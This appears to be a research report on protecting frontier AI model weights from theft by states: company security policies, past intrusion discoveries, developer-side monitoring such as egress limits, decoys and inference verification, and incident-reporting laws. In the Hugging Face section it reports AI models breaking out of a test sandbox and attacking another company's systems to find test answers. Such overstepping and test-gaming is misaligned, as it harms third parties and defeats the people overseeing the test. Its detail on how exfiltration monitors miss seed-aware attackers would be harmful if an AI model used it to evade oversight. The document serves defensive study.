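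Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it recommends that developers make a strong case that theft of their weights would not help even attackers backed by leading states to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at SL4.

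Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the change, reports that Anthropic also cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

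Anthropic's current protections grew out of a standard called ASL-3, which was part of its policy by 2024. The company first applied the standard in May 2025, with security measures to protect weights "against non-state threat actors". That month, it also narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and from any insider working for a state. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, Anthropic aims for high protection against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says it cannot assure a specific level of protection against future attackers.

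In the same roadmap, Anthropic sets a target of 1 July 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. It also says AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, months before that date. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had already met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the industry should therefore now have security at about SL4. Anthropic has built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, but in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

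Hacking ability does not trigger any of these recommendations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, points out that the policy has no threshold for it, even though hacking accounted for more of the changes in that assessment than any other subject.

**Google DeepMind.** Its framework recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous ability.

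| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Greatly help with cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Help less capable groups cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | SL4 |

SL2+, a level Google DeepMind added to RAND's scale, includes extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company accepts that states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft. This argument is stronger for a public leak than for a covert theft, because people who don't know that a state has the weights have less reason to adapt.

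Google DeepMind wants the whole industry to adopt SL4 for fully automated research, and does not recommend SL5 for anything. It can accept a lower level than it recommends if it judges the security adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

OpenAI describes its security measures without naming the attackers they should stop. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers encrypted weights, access approval by several people, restricted outgoing traffic and outside audits. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* promises protection against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service.

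In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. That month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and protection for weights, again without specifying which attackers these measures would stop. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further controls, mainly to keep AI models from breaking out of their test environments. Some of these controls, such as tighter limits on internet access, could also hinder a thief.

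None of the three companies claims it could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Even SL4, the highest security level that Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend, would not be enough. *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, predicted that the weights of the most powerful future models would be among the most sought-after resources in history. A commenter replied that protecting them would take more than SL5, and objected that an earlier Anthropic standard was therefore too weak.

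The companies' defences may be stronger than their published commitments. Anthropic leaves details out of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and Google DeepMind says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. But outsiders cannot confirm this from the documents, and none of the three companies has given them reason to rule out theft by a leading state.

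## How hidden state intrusions have been discovered

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state secretly stole a leading model's weights, so investigators have no such case to learn from. But states have secretly broken into many other organisations, and some of those intrusions were discovered months or years later. How they were discovered gives some idea of which mistakes would expose a weight thief.

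### The closest case so far

In the nearest case from 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October. The Californian company runs and trains AI models for other businesses. On 9 November, it announced that the intruders had accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data, but *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

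This was the work of criminals rather than a covert theft by a state. They mainly wanted login credentials that would let them resell access to AI models. Fireworks noticed the second break-in within a day, but its customers took longer to find out. Notion, which makes workplace software, first heard of the incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data.

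A victim can also keep a break-in secret. Early in 2023 someone got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of how the company designs its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, 2024).

### How long intruders stay hidden

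Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations during 2025. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

The victim found the first evidence itself in 52 per cent of cases. An outsider told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attacker did in the other 14 per cent, usually to demand money. A covert thief would not announce itself, and among the cases that the attacker did not reveal, outsiders were first in about 40 per cent. Outsiders also tend to be slower. According to longform.social, Mandiant's medians are 25 days for break-ins that outsiders reported and 9 days for those that victims found.

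Even the shorter of these times is long enough to copy a model. Over 122 days, an intruder could send out a terabyte at less than one megabit per second, which is slower than an ordinary video stream.

Some espionage groups go undetected for much longer than 122 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that these groups hide in routers and other network equipment that can't run the usual software for detecting intruders. Break-ins that used BRICKSTORM, a tool for hiding in such equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they can no longer tell how it got in.

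All of these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Half of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated came to light within 122 days, but that doesn't mean half of all espionage does. If Mandiant's cases are typical of the ones people find, then:

share of all intrusions found within 122 days = share ever found ÷ 2

Nobody knows what share of espionage intrusions victims eventually find, but if it were 40 per cent, only 20 per cent would come to light within 122 days. The 34 per cent figure has the same limitation. It describes who reported first in the cases that someone noticed, so it does not mean that outsiders notice a third of all break-ins.

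### Five intrusions

The statistics don't show what led to the intruders' discovery, so five individual cases follow. Four involved hackers whom governments or researchers have linked to a state, and AI models carried out the fifth.

| Case | Time before discovery | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 15 months | FireEye, another victim | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
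| Microsoft cloud email | About a month | The US State Department, a customer | An unusual program reading mailboxes |
| NXP | More than two years | Investigators of a break-in at an airline | Connections to NXP's network |
| NSA hacking tools | At least two years | Symantec, a security company | Use of the tools on other people's computers |
| Hugging Face | A few days | Hugging Face, the victim | A combination of suspicious signals |

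**SolarWinds** makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. According to the company's timeline, intruders were in its systems by September 2019. They added hidden code to an Orion update, which up to 18,000 customers installed from March 2020 onwards. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the hackers had gone on to exploit organisations including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

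One of these was FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant. Late in 2020 its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and the employee said the phone wasn't theirs. FireEye found that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences, and traced the break-in to the Orion update. It published its findings on 13 December.

The US Justice Department had come close to the same discovery about six months earlier. According to a 2023 investigation in Wired, department staff saw a server running Orion send out unusual traffic and called in Mandiant and Microsoft. SolarWinds looked for a flaw in its software and found none. The traffic was a sign of the intrusion, but the people involved didn't understand what it meant.

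**Microsoft cloud email.** A group linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, the kind used to certify that a user had logged in. This let the group forge the certificates and read other people's email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, reported in 2024 that the group had got into mailboxes at 22 organisations.

Microsoft dated the start of the email theft to 15 May 2023. The State Department detected it on 15 June, using an alarm its security team had written two years earlier to flag unusual mailbox access. The alarm relied on detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with its more expensive licences, so many other customers could not have run it.

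Stealing the key is more like stealing weights, because copying either one leaves the original in place. The board found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The theft was discovered only because the group used the key on Microsoft's own servers, where a customer could see the results.

**NXP.** The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a group called Chimera, which researchers have linked to China, had access to the chipmaker NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The hackers logged in to employees' accounts with passwords from earlier leaks at other companies, and came back every few weeks to look for new material. They copied chip designs and sent them out through ordinary cloud storage services such as Dropbox and Google Drive.

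The same group had broken into Transavia, a Dutch airline, in 2019. Investigators of that breach found connections to NXP's network, which led them to the older and more valuable theft. NXP told NRC that it had suffered no material damage, partly because the stolen designs were too complex to copy easily. The public did not get a full account until almost four years after the intrusion ended.

**NSA hacking tools.** In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group, Buckeye, had been using versions of some of them since March 2016, about a year before they were published. Symantec found traces of the tools on computers in several countries, including Belgium and the Philippines.

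Buckeye may have obtained the NSA's tools without breaking into the agency. Symantec thought the group had most likely recorded an attack made with the tools and built its own version from what it captured. If so, the NSA exposed its tools to Buckeye by using them, and Buckeye exposed its copies to Symantec in the same way.

**Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but broke out and looked for the test answers online. According to OpenAI, the models reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July and adds that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

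Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly because it was using a language model to pick out suspicious combinations of events from its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an AI system had attacked the company and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, who was responsible.

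OpenAI had already seen parts of the problem. On 27 June its monitoring flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that someone had taken control of a server the models used. They shut it down, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

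An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate further. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the models had stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could identify the source within hours once they compared records. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

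OpenAI's models are a poor guide to how a careful state would behave, because they made thousands of failed attempts and left files in a shared account. But the case is good evidence that a victim can detect a break-in within days and still not know who did it. If a foreign intelligence service had been responsible, it would have had no reason to compare records with the victim.

### Which of these mistakes a weight thief would have to make

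These intruders were exposed for one or more of these reasons: they had other victims, they reused infrastructure, or they used what they had stolen where someone else could see it.

A hacking campaign with more victims is more likely to be discovered, because any of them might notice it. If each victim has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing, a campaign against 109 organisations, roughly the number that the hackers exploited through SolarWinds, would be discovered about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a campaign against a single organisation. Real victims are not independent or equally alert, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

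A weight thief needs to steal from only one developer, but may have to go through other companies to get there, such as a cloud provider or a contractor, and any of them might notice. The criminals who reached Fireworks' development machines got in through a cloud company that hosted the machines. A thief who recruits one of the developer's employees doesn't need to break into any other company. Using the same method against several developers is riskier, because a discovery at any of them could lead investigators to the rest.

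A thief can avoid reusing infrastructure, but setting up new servers, accounts and hacking tools for every operation takes money and time. A state that runs many operations a year has good reason to reuse its tools. It could pay for a separate set for a top-priority target, but it would still need somewhere to send the files, and even a previously unused account or rented server could leave a trace.

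Stolen weights differ from the stolen signing key and hacking tools mainly in how the thief uses them. The key was useless unless the group presented it to Microsoft's servers, and a hacking tool does nothing until it runs on a target's computer. A thief can run weights on its own machines and, if Banerjee is right, a state has little commercial reason to show them to anyone.

If a state used a stolen model to find security flaws and then attacked foreign networks, the victims might notice the attacks. They would see the flaw and the attacker's software, but these would not necessarily identify the model that found the flaw. The attacker could have used a public model, a domestic one or skilled people.

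A careful weight thief could therefore avoid all three mistakes, though avoiding the first two depends on the route it takes and how much it will spend. We can't infer from the five cases how often intruders manage this, because an intruder who made none of these mistakes would not be on the list.

### What intelligence services could find out

An intelligence service can look for evidence inside the thief's own organisation, through its messages, people and computers, without waiting for the thief to make a mistake in public.

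**Intercepted communications.** Officials might discuss a theft by phone or message, ask for chips to run the model or report their success to superiors. Encryption usually hides the content of messages, but an agency watching international cables can still see when data moved, how much and between which addresses. A terabyte transfer from a developer to an unfamiliar server would look suspicious, but it could be an ordinary backup, and a patient thief could split the transfer into small pieces.

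An agency can also store messages it can't yet read. In the Venona project, US codebreakers worked on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, sometimes years after Soviet officers had sent them. One of the first they read, in 1946, listed scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. The telegrams later helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

A theft of weights could be discovered in a similar way. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. US agencies could do the same with a thief's messages, so a theft that looks hidden today might come to light years from now, though the stolen model would probably be obsolete by then.

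**Human sources.** Someone inside a foreign agency or laboratory could explain a model's origin, which intercepted data might not reveal. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, handed over thousands of documents about the Soviet programme for stealing Western technology. The documents listed what Soviet agents had obtained and what they still wanted.

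Vetrov was useful because he worked in the department that ran the thefts. A source who only used a stolen model might not know it was stolen, particularly if the state had told users that it was developed domestically. A source can also be mistaken or repeat a rumour, so an agency would want other evidence before accusing anyone.

**Seized or hacked computers.** A copy of the weights would be the best evidence. Police can seize a server that a thief has rented in a friendly country. When British police and their partners took over the servers of the criminal group LockBit in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid the group to delete it. A state would probably move stolen weights home quickly, but a server it abandoned might still contain logs or part of a file.

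To watch computers inside the thief's country, an agency would have to break into them. Dutch newspapers reported in 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service had got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky, a Russian security company, seen Russian hackers using Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets and told the NSA. Kaspersky denied knowingly helping the hackers.

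Neither method would work well against a model running on an isolated network in a guarded building. An agency might need an insider to plant a device or carry a drive out.

Even if the agency had a file, it would need something to compare the file with. If the model had never been public, only its developer would have the original weights. The developer could provide hashes or a fingerprint, but might suspect a theft when asked for them. The agency could avoid this by collecting fingerprints from all the leading developers in advance.

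### Why a government might say nothing

A government that discovered a theft would often have good reason to keep quiet. A public accusation could help the thief work out how the government knew. If only 20 people know about the theft, and one of them is the government's source, an announcement could put that person in danger. If the government had tapped the thief's network, it would probably lose access as soon as the thief changed its equipment.

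The US government kept Venona secret from the public until 1995, although the Soviet Union had learned of it from its own agents by the late 1940s. The codebreakers' evidence pointed to Theodore Hall, another physicist who had worked on the bomb, but the government never charged him. Using the telegrams in court would have revealed the project.

A government may also stay quiet so that it can use what it knows. After France shared Vetrov's documents with the US, the CIA arranged for Soviet buyers to receive faulty designs and components, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official who proposed the idea. This would not have worked if the US had announced that it knew what the Soviet Union was looking for. A modern agency might want to watch how a thief uses a stolen model, or try to pass the thief an altered version of the next one.

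Telling only the victim would be less risky, and governments often do it. But the victim has to act on the warning, perhaps by closing the route the thief used, calling in outside investigators or telling its investors, and the thief could notice any of these. The details may also be classified, in which case the government can share them only with staff who have security clearance. Hiring former intelligence officers, as Constantin reports that AI companies are doing, may make such conversations easier, but it doesn't give the companies access to the government's files.

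The agency that discovers an intrusion may not be on the victim's side. Intelligence services sometimes steal material that other services have already stolen, a practice known as fourth-party collection. A third country that found a stolen American model on a Chinese server could copy it, and would then have the same reasons for secrecy as the original thief.

Governments sometimes go public, as three US agencies did in their September 2026 advisory on distillation. That was probably easier than announcing a theft of weights would be. The developers had their own records of the queries, and Anthropic had already published some of its findings, so the agencies could make the accusation without revealing much about their secret sources. A warning could also help other companies block the same accounts and methods.

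The only evidence of a covert weight theft might come from a spy or a tapped network, and a warning could not recover the stolen copy. A government might still go public to justify sanctions or push developers to improve their security. Outside observers would then have to decide how far to trust the accusation without seeing the evidence.

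## What only the developer can see while weights are being taken

Only the developer is well placed to notice weights being copied as it happens, because the thief has to get through machines that the developer runs or rents. An intelligence service usually learns of the theft after the thief has the files. The theft may leave traces on the developer's machines, such as a record of someone reading the weight files, an unusual flow of outgoing data, contact with a decoy file, or a change to the software on a server. Outside observers see none of these traces, so they can only estimate how likely the developer would be to notice a theft.

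### Who read the files

An access log records who opened a file, when, and from which machine. RAND includes one even at its lowest security level, and at the next level adds a record of every sensitive interaction with the weights.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise any access to its weights. An intruder who has stolen one employee's password still needs a second person to approve the request, and that person may ask the employee about it.

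Most entries in an access log are harmless, such as servers reading the weights when they start up or researchers loading them for experiments. If a developer had 10,000 legitimate reads a day and its alarm wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, to find a theft that might happen once. Staff can also misjudge a real alarm, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 when they let a hacking test continue after monitoring had flagged it.

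### Decoys and altered servers

Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A decoy, or honeypot, might be a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model, or a password that opens nothing useful. Nobody needs it for their work, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. If a folder holds one real file and four decoys, a thief who can't tell them apart and picks at random has an 80 per cent chance of opening a decoy first. Decoys work less well against employees who use the real file every day.

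An intruder may also change the software on a server. RAND recommends comparing machines frequently with a "gold image", a reference copy of how they should be set up. If a program's hash differs from the one in the reference copy, the program has changed. The change may be a routine update, so the developer also needs a record of approved changes. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had tightened its procedures for approving changes and that it used a list of approved programs to control what could run on staff computers.

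The comparison is reliable only if the reference copy is clean. In the SolarWinds case, the hidden code arrived inside an official update, so a reference copy made after the update would have contained it too.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold them. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as "preliminary". Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, it also had to work out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems.

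Anthropic wrote in its fuller report on these measures that it might change them as it learned more, so an outsider can't assume the 2025 description still holds. For defence against leading state services, RAND recommends limits built into the hardware, which are harder for an intruder to remove than software limits.

A developer that serves customers can't cut outgoing data to zero, because it has to send them the model's answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes per English word, that is 600 GB of plain text a day. A single limit on outgoing data high enough to allow all of that text would also allow a terabyte to leave in less than two days.

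Separate limits for each server are much tighter. If 1,000 servers shared the work equally, each would need to send only 0.6 GB a day. At that rate, one server would take more than four years to send a terabyte. The developer still has to make exceptions for legitimate transfers of the weights, for example to a new data centre.

### Why a slower theft is easier to catch

A limit on outgoing data does not have to stop a theft to be useful, because a slower theft gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is d on each day, and the days are independent, then:

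chance that a theft goes unnoticed = (1 − d)^(number of days)

The table uses a 2 per cent chance of detection per day and a model of one terabyte.

| Data a thief can send per day | Length of the theft | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 day | 98% |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 82% |
| 20 GB | 50 days | 36% |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 2% |

After 200 days the model may also be out of date. But thieves may be able to send a compressed copy, which would take less than the time given in the table. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still supports limits on uploads and on transfers between a developer's own systems.

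The assumption that days are independent matters even more. A monitor that misses a theft on Monday because it doesn't cover that part of the network will miss it on Tuesday as well, so slowing a thief down helps only if the monitor covers the route the thief uses. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitor doesn't cover the thief's route, and otherwise a 4 per cent chance of detection per day. The chance of detection on the first day is still 2 per cent, but a 200-day theft now goes unnoticed about half the time.

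### Checking the model's answers

Since the answers have to leave, an intruder who controlled a server running the model could try to send stolen data out in them. Inference verification is a defence against this. (Inference means running a trained model.) It works as follows:

1. The service records each prompt and answer, the version of the model, and the seed for the random numbers used to produce the answer.
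2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random.
3. It repeats the computation with a clean copy of the same model, using the same prompt and seed.
4. It checks whether each token the customer received is the one it expected.

The seed makes the comparison possible. The software uses random numbers to choose each token, so a repeat with the same seed should produce the same tokens.

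Small differences remain even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of additions affects the rounding, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). Occasionally this changes which token the software picks. *DiFR* describes a way to distinguish these harmless differences from errors and tampering.

*DiFR* is a method for open-weight models, where customers can get a reference copy and check a provider themselves. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights can run this check.

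The trusted machine doesn't need to check everything. If 1 per cent of answers were abnormal, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n would be:

chance of finding one = 1 − 0.99^n

For a sample of 460, this is 99 per cent, provided that the check correctly flags abnormal answers. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the machine already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once.

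### How much the check could slow a thief

A team that included Keri Warr of Anthropic published a detailed test of inference verification in November 2025. Instead of guessing what an attacker might do, the team calculated the most information that could get past the check. For each token:

most information that can leak, in bits ≤ log₂(number of tokens the check would accept)

At any one point in the text, at most about 17.6 bits can leak if the check would accept any of 200,000 tokens, and none can leak if it would accept only one.

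The team tested the check on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, in up to 500 tokens. When the team repeated the computation, more than 98 per cent of tokens were the same, so the check could be strict. On the largest model, the check cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Stealing weights through the model's answers would then take more than 200 days instead of one (the difference between the first and last rows of the table above). The check wrongly classed about 0.01 per cent of legitimate tokens as dangerous. It did slightly worse with prompts of several thousand tokens.

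The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper limit, and the team expected real attackers to manage much less. But the calculation assumes that the trusted machine is clean, that the records are complete and that nobody can predict which answers it will check. The method only detects a leak, so to stop one the developer has to act on the result, for instance by isolating the server or holding back answers until they pass the check.

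### Why single warnings are not enough

A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent per token is low, but a busy service produces billions of tokens. If the developer raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, and errors were independent, then:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.9999^(number of tokens)

After 50,000 honest tokens, which is only a few hundred answers, this is already above 99 per cent.

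Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found much the same in practice in their follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, which applied the 2025 classification to four open models. For each test they assembled 1,000 sequences of 250 answers, drawn at random from a fixed set. An alarm triggered by the first dangerous token went off in 98.4 to 100 per cent of the sequences of normal traffic, but in none of the sequences from the simpler of two attacks.

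The 2025 team classified individual tokens and left each developer to decide how many warnings should count as an alarm, so it did not propose this alarm rule. The result shows that one dangerous token is a poor reason to raise an alarm, but it does not contradict the team's calculation of how much could leak.

### Adding up the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a monitor that adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by:

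factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind rare in normal traffic, and 0 otherwise. q is the rate of such answers in normal traffic, which the researchers deliberately estimate on the high side. λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor must choose it before seeing the answer.

Suppose q is 10 per cent and λ is 2. An unusual answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. In normal traffic, the average factor is:

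0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow in normal traffic. If an attack made half the answers unusual, the score would typically grow by about 50 per cent with each answer and pass 200 after about 13.

The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 200. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows. The chance of reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, however long the gambler plays. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent in case they have underestimated q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each based on a different definition of an unusual mismatch.

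In the tests, the detection method raised no false alarms on the four models. The table shows how often it detected attacks within 250 answers. The simpler attacker doesn't know the seed, while the stronger one knows it and leaks data at one of three speeds.

| Model | Seed unknown | Seed known, slow leak | Seed known, medium leak | Seed known, fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
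| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the simpler attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Against the stronger attacker, it never raised an alarm in six of the twelve settings, and in two others it raised one less than 6 per cent of the time.

Most of the failures were on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. When the researchers repeated honest answers from these two models, about 1.7 per cent of tokens differed, compared with around 0.5 per cent for the other two, so an attack stood out less. The mixture-of-experts design may be the cause, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to show it.

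These failures are less serious for weights than they look, because even the fast leak carried only about 0.03 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, or more than five years of OpenAI's entire output at the level Altman gave in 2024. A service producing ten times as many tokens would still need more than six months. Small secrets such as passwords could leak much sooner, and the researchers acknowledge that their monitor does not prevent this.

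The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the developer measures normal traffic while it knows the server is clean, and measures it again if the model, the software or the mix of prompts changes. The researchers ran one request at a time, but a commercial service handles many together, which can cause more harmless differences. The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading closed models.

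### What this monitoring does not cover

Traffic limits and answer checks apply only to data that crosses a monitored connection, and a thief may have other ways to copy the weights.

| Gap | Why the monitoring may miss it | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Their access can look like ordinary work | Fewer people with access, and software that makes copying harder |
| Physical media | A drive leaves through the door, not the network | Searches for unauthorised devices, and a ban on devices near the weights |
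| Backups | They may be on systems that staff watch less closely | Monitoring of every copy |
| Partners' copies | The developer may not see the partner's logs | Suppliers with security to match the developer's own |
| Altered logs | The record of the theft may be missing or false | Hardware protection for the logs |

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. A second approver helps against one dishonest employee, unless the approver treats the request as routine. An employee whose job involves moving weights between data centres might have a good reason for a transfer that would look alarming from anyone else.

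Encryption protects a backup only while the key stays secret, and a limit on large transfers does little to protect the key because it is so small. When a partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer may have to rely on that partner to report a theft. After the break-ins at Fireworks AI, at least one customer waited weeks for a warning that its data might be affected.

Altered logs are the most awkward gap because every other check depends on accurate logs. One way to detect tampering is to hash each record when the system writes it and keep the hashes on a separate machine. An edited record will no longer match its hash, and a deleted record will leave behind a hash with no matching record. This doesn't help if the intruder already controls the logging system and makes it write false records from the start. The developer also has to keep the logs long enough. If a company deletes logs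 after 90 days, as many do, and discovers a 200-day theft on its last day, it will have no logs from the first 110 days.

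## What developers must report and what an examiner can check

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights may prefer to tell nobody, so outsiders depend partly on laws that require a report. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, but they cover a theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has no such condition, but the reports are confidential. A developer also can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and someone has to examine its systems to find out whether it would notice one.

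### The three US laws

The state laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, this includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury". Lawyers could argue whether the injury condition also applies to access and modification. It clearly applies to exfiltration, so under this definition a developer does not have to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

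A theft could also count if it led to a catastrophe, but that threshold is much higher. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model doing certain things, such as helping to make a biological weapon. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage, so a developer wouldn't have to report a theft just because its share price fell.

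New York and Illinois copied California's definition. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, both use the same wording on weights, including the condition of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

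The states differ more on timing. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York gives them 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this period starts when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief test stops a developer from gaining time by putting off the decision. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

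In Illinois, incident reporting probably starts in January 2027 with the rest of the law, because the Act sets a later date, 1 January 2028, only for the audits and for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists incident reports among the duties that start on the later date.

Some reporting threshold makes sense, because "unauthorized access" could otherwise include an employee who opens the wrong folder. But a threshold based on injury leaves out nearly every covert theft, since a thief who uses the weights in secret is unlikely to cause a traceable injury.

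### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, whose rules on stolen weights are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the code must report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. They must also report a breach if they suspect such a link "with reasonable likelihood", and both requirements apply even if nobody was hurt.

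The rule covers incidents that the "involvement" of a model "led to", which fits a model that copies itself better than a thief who copies a file. But the code's glossary defines exfiltration as the "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor", which removes most of the doubt about whether human theft counts.

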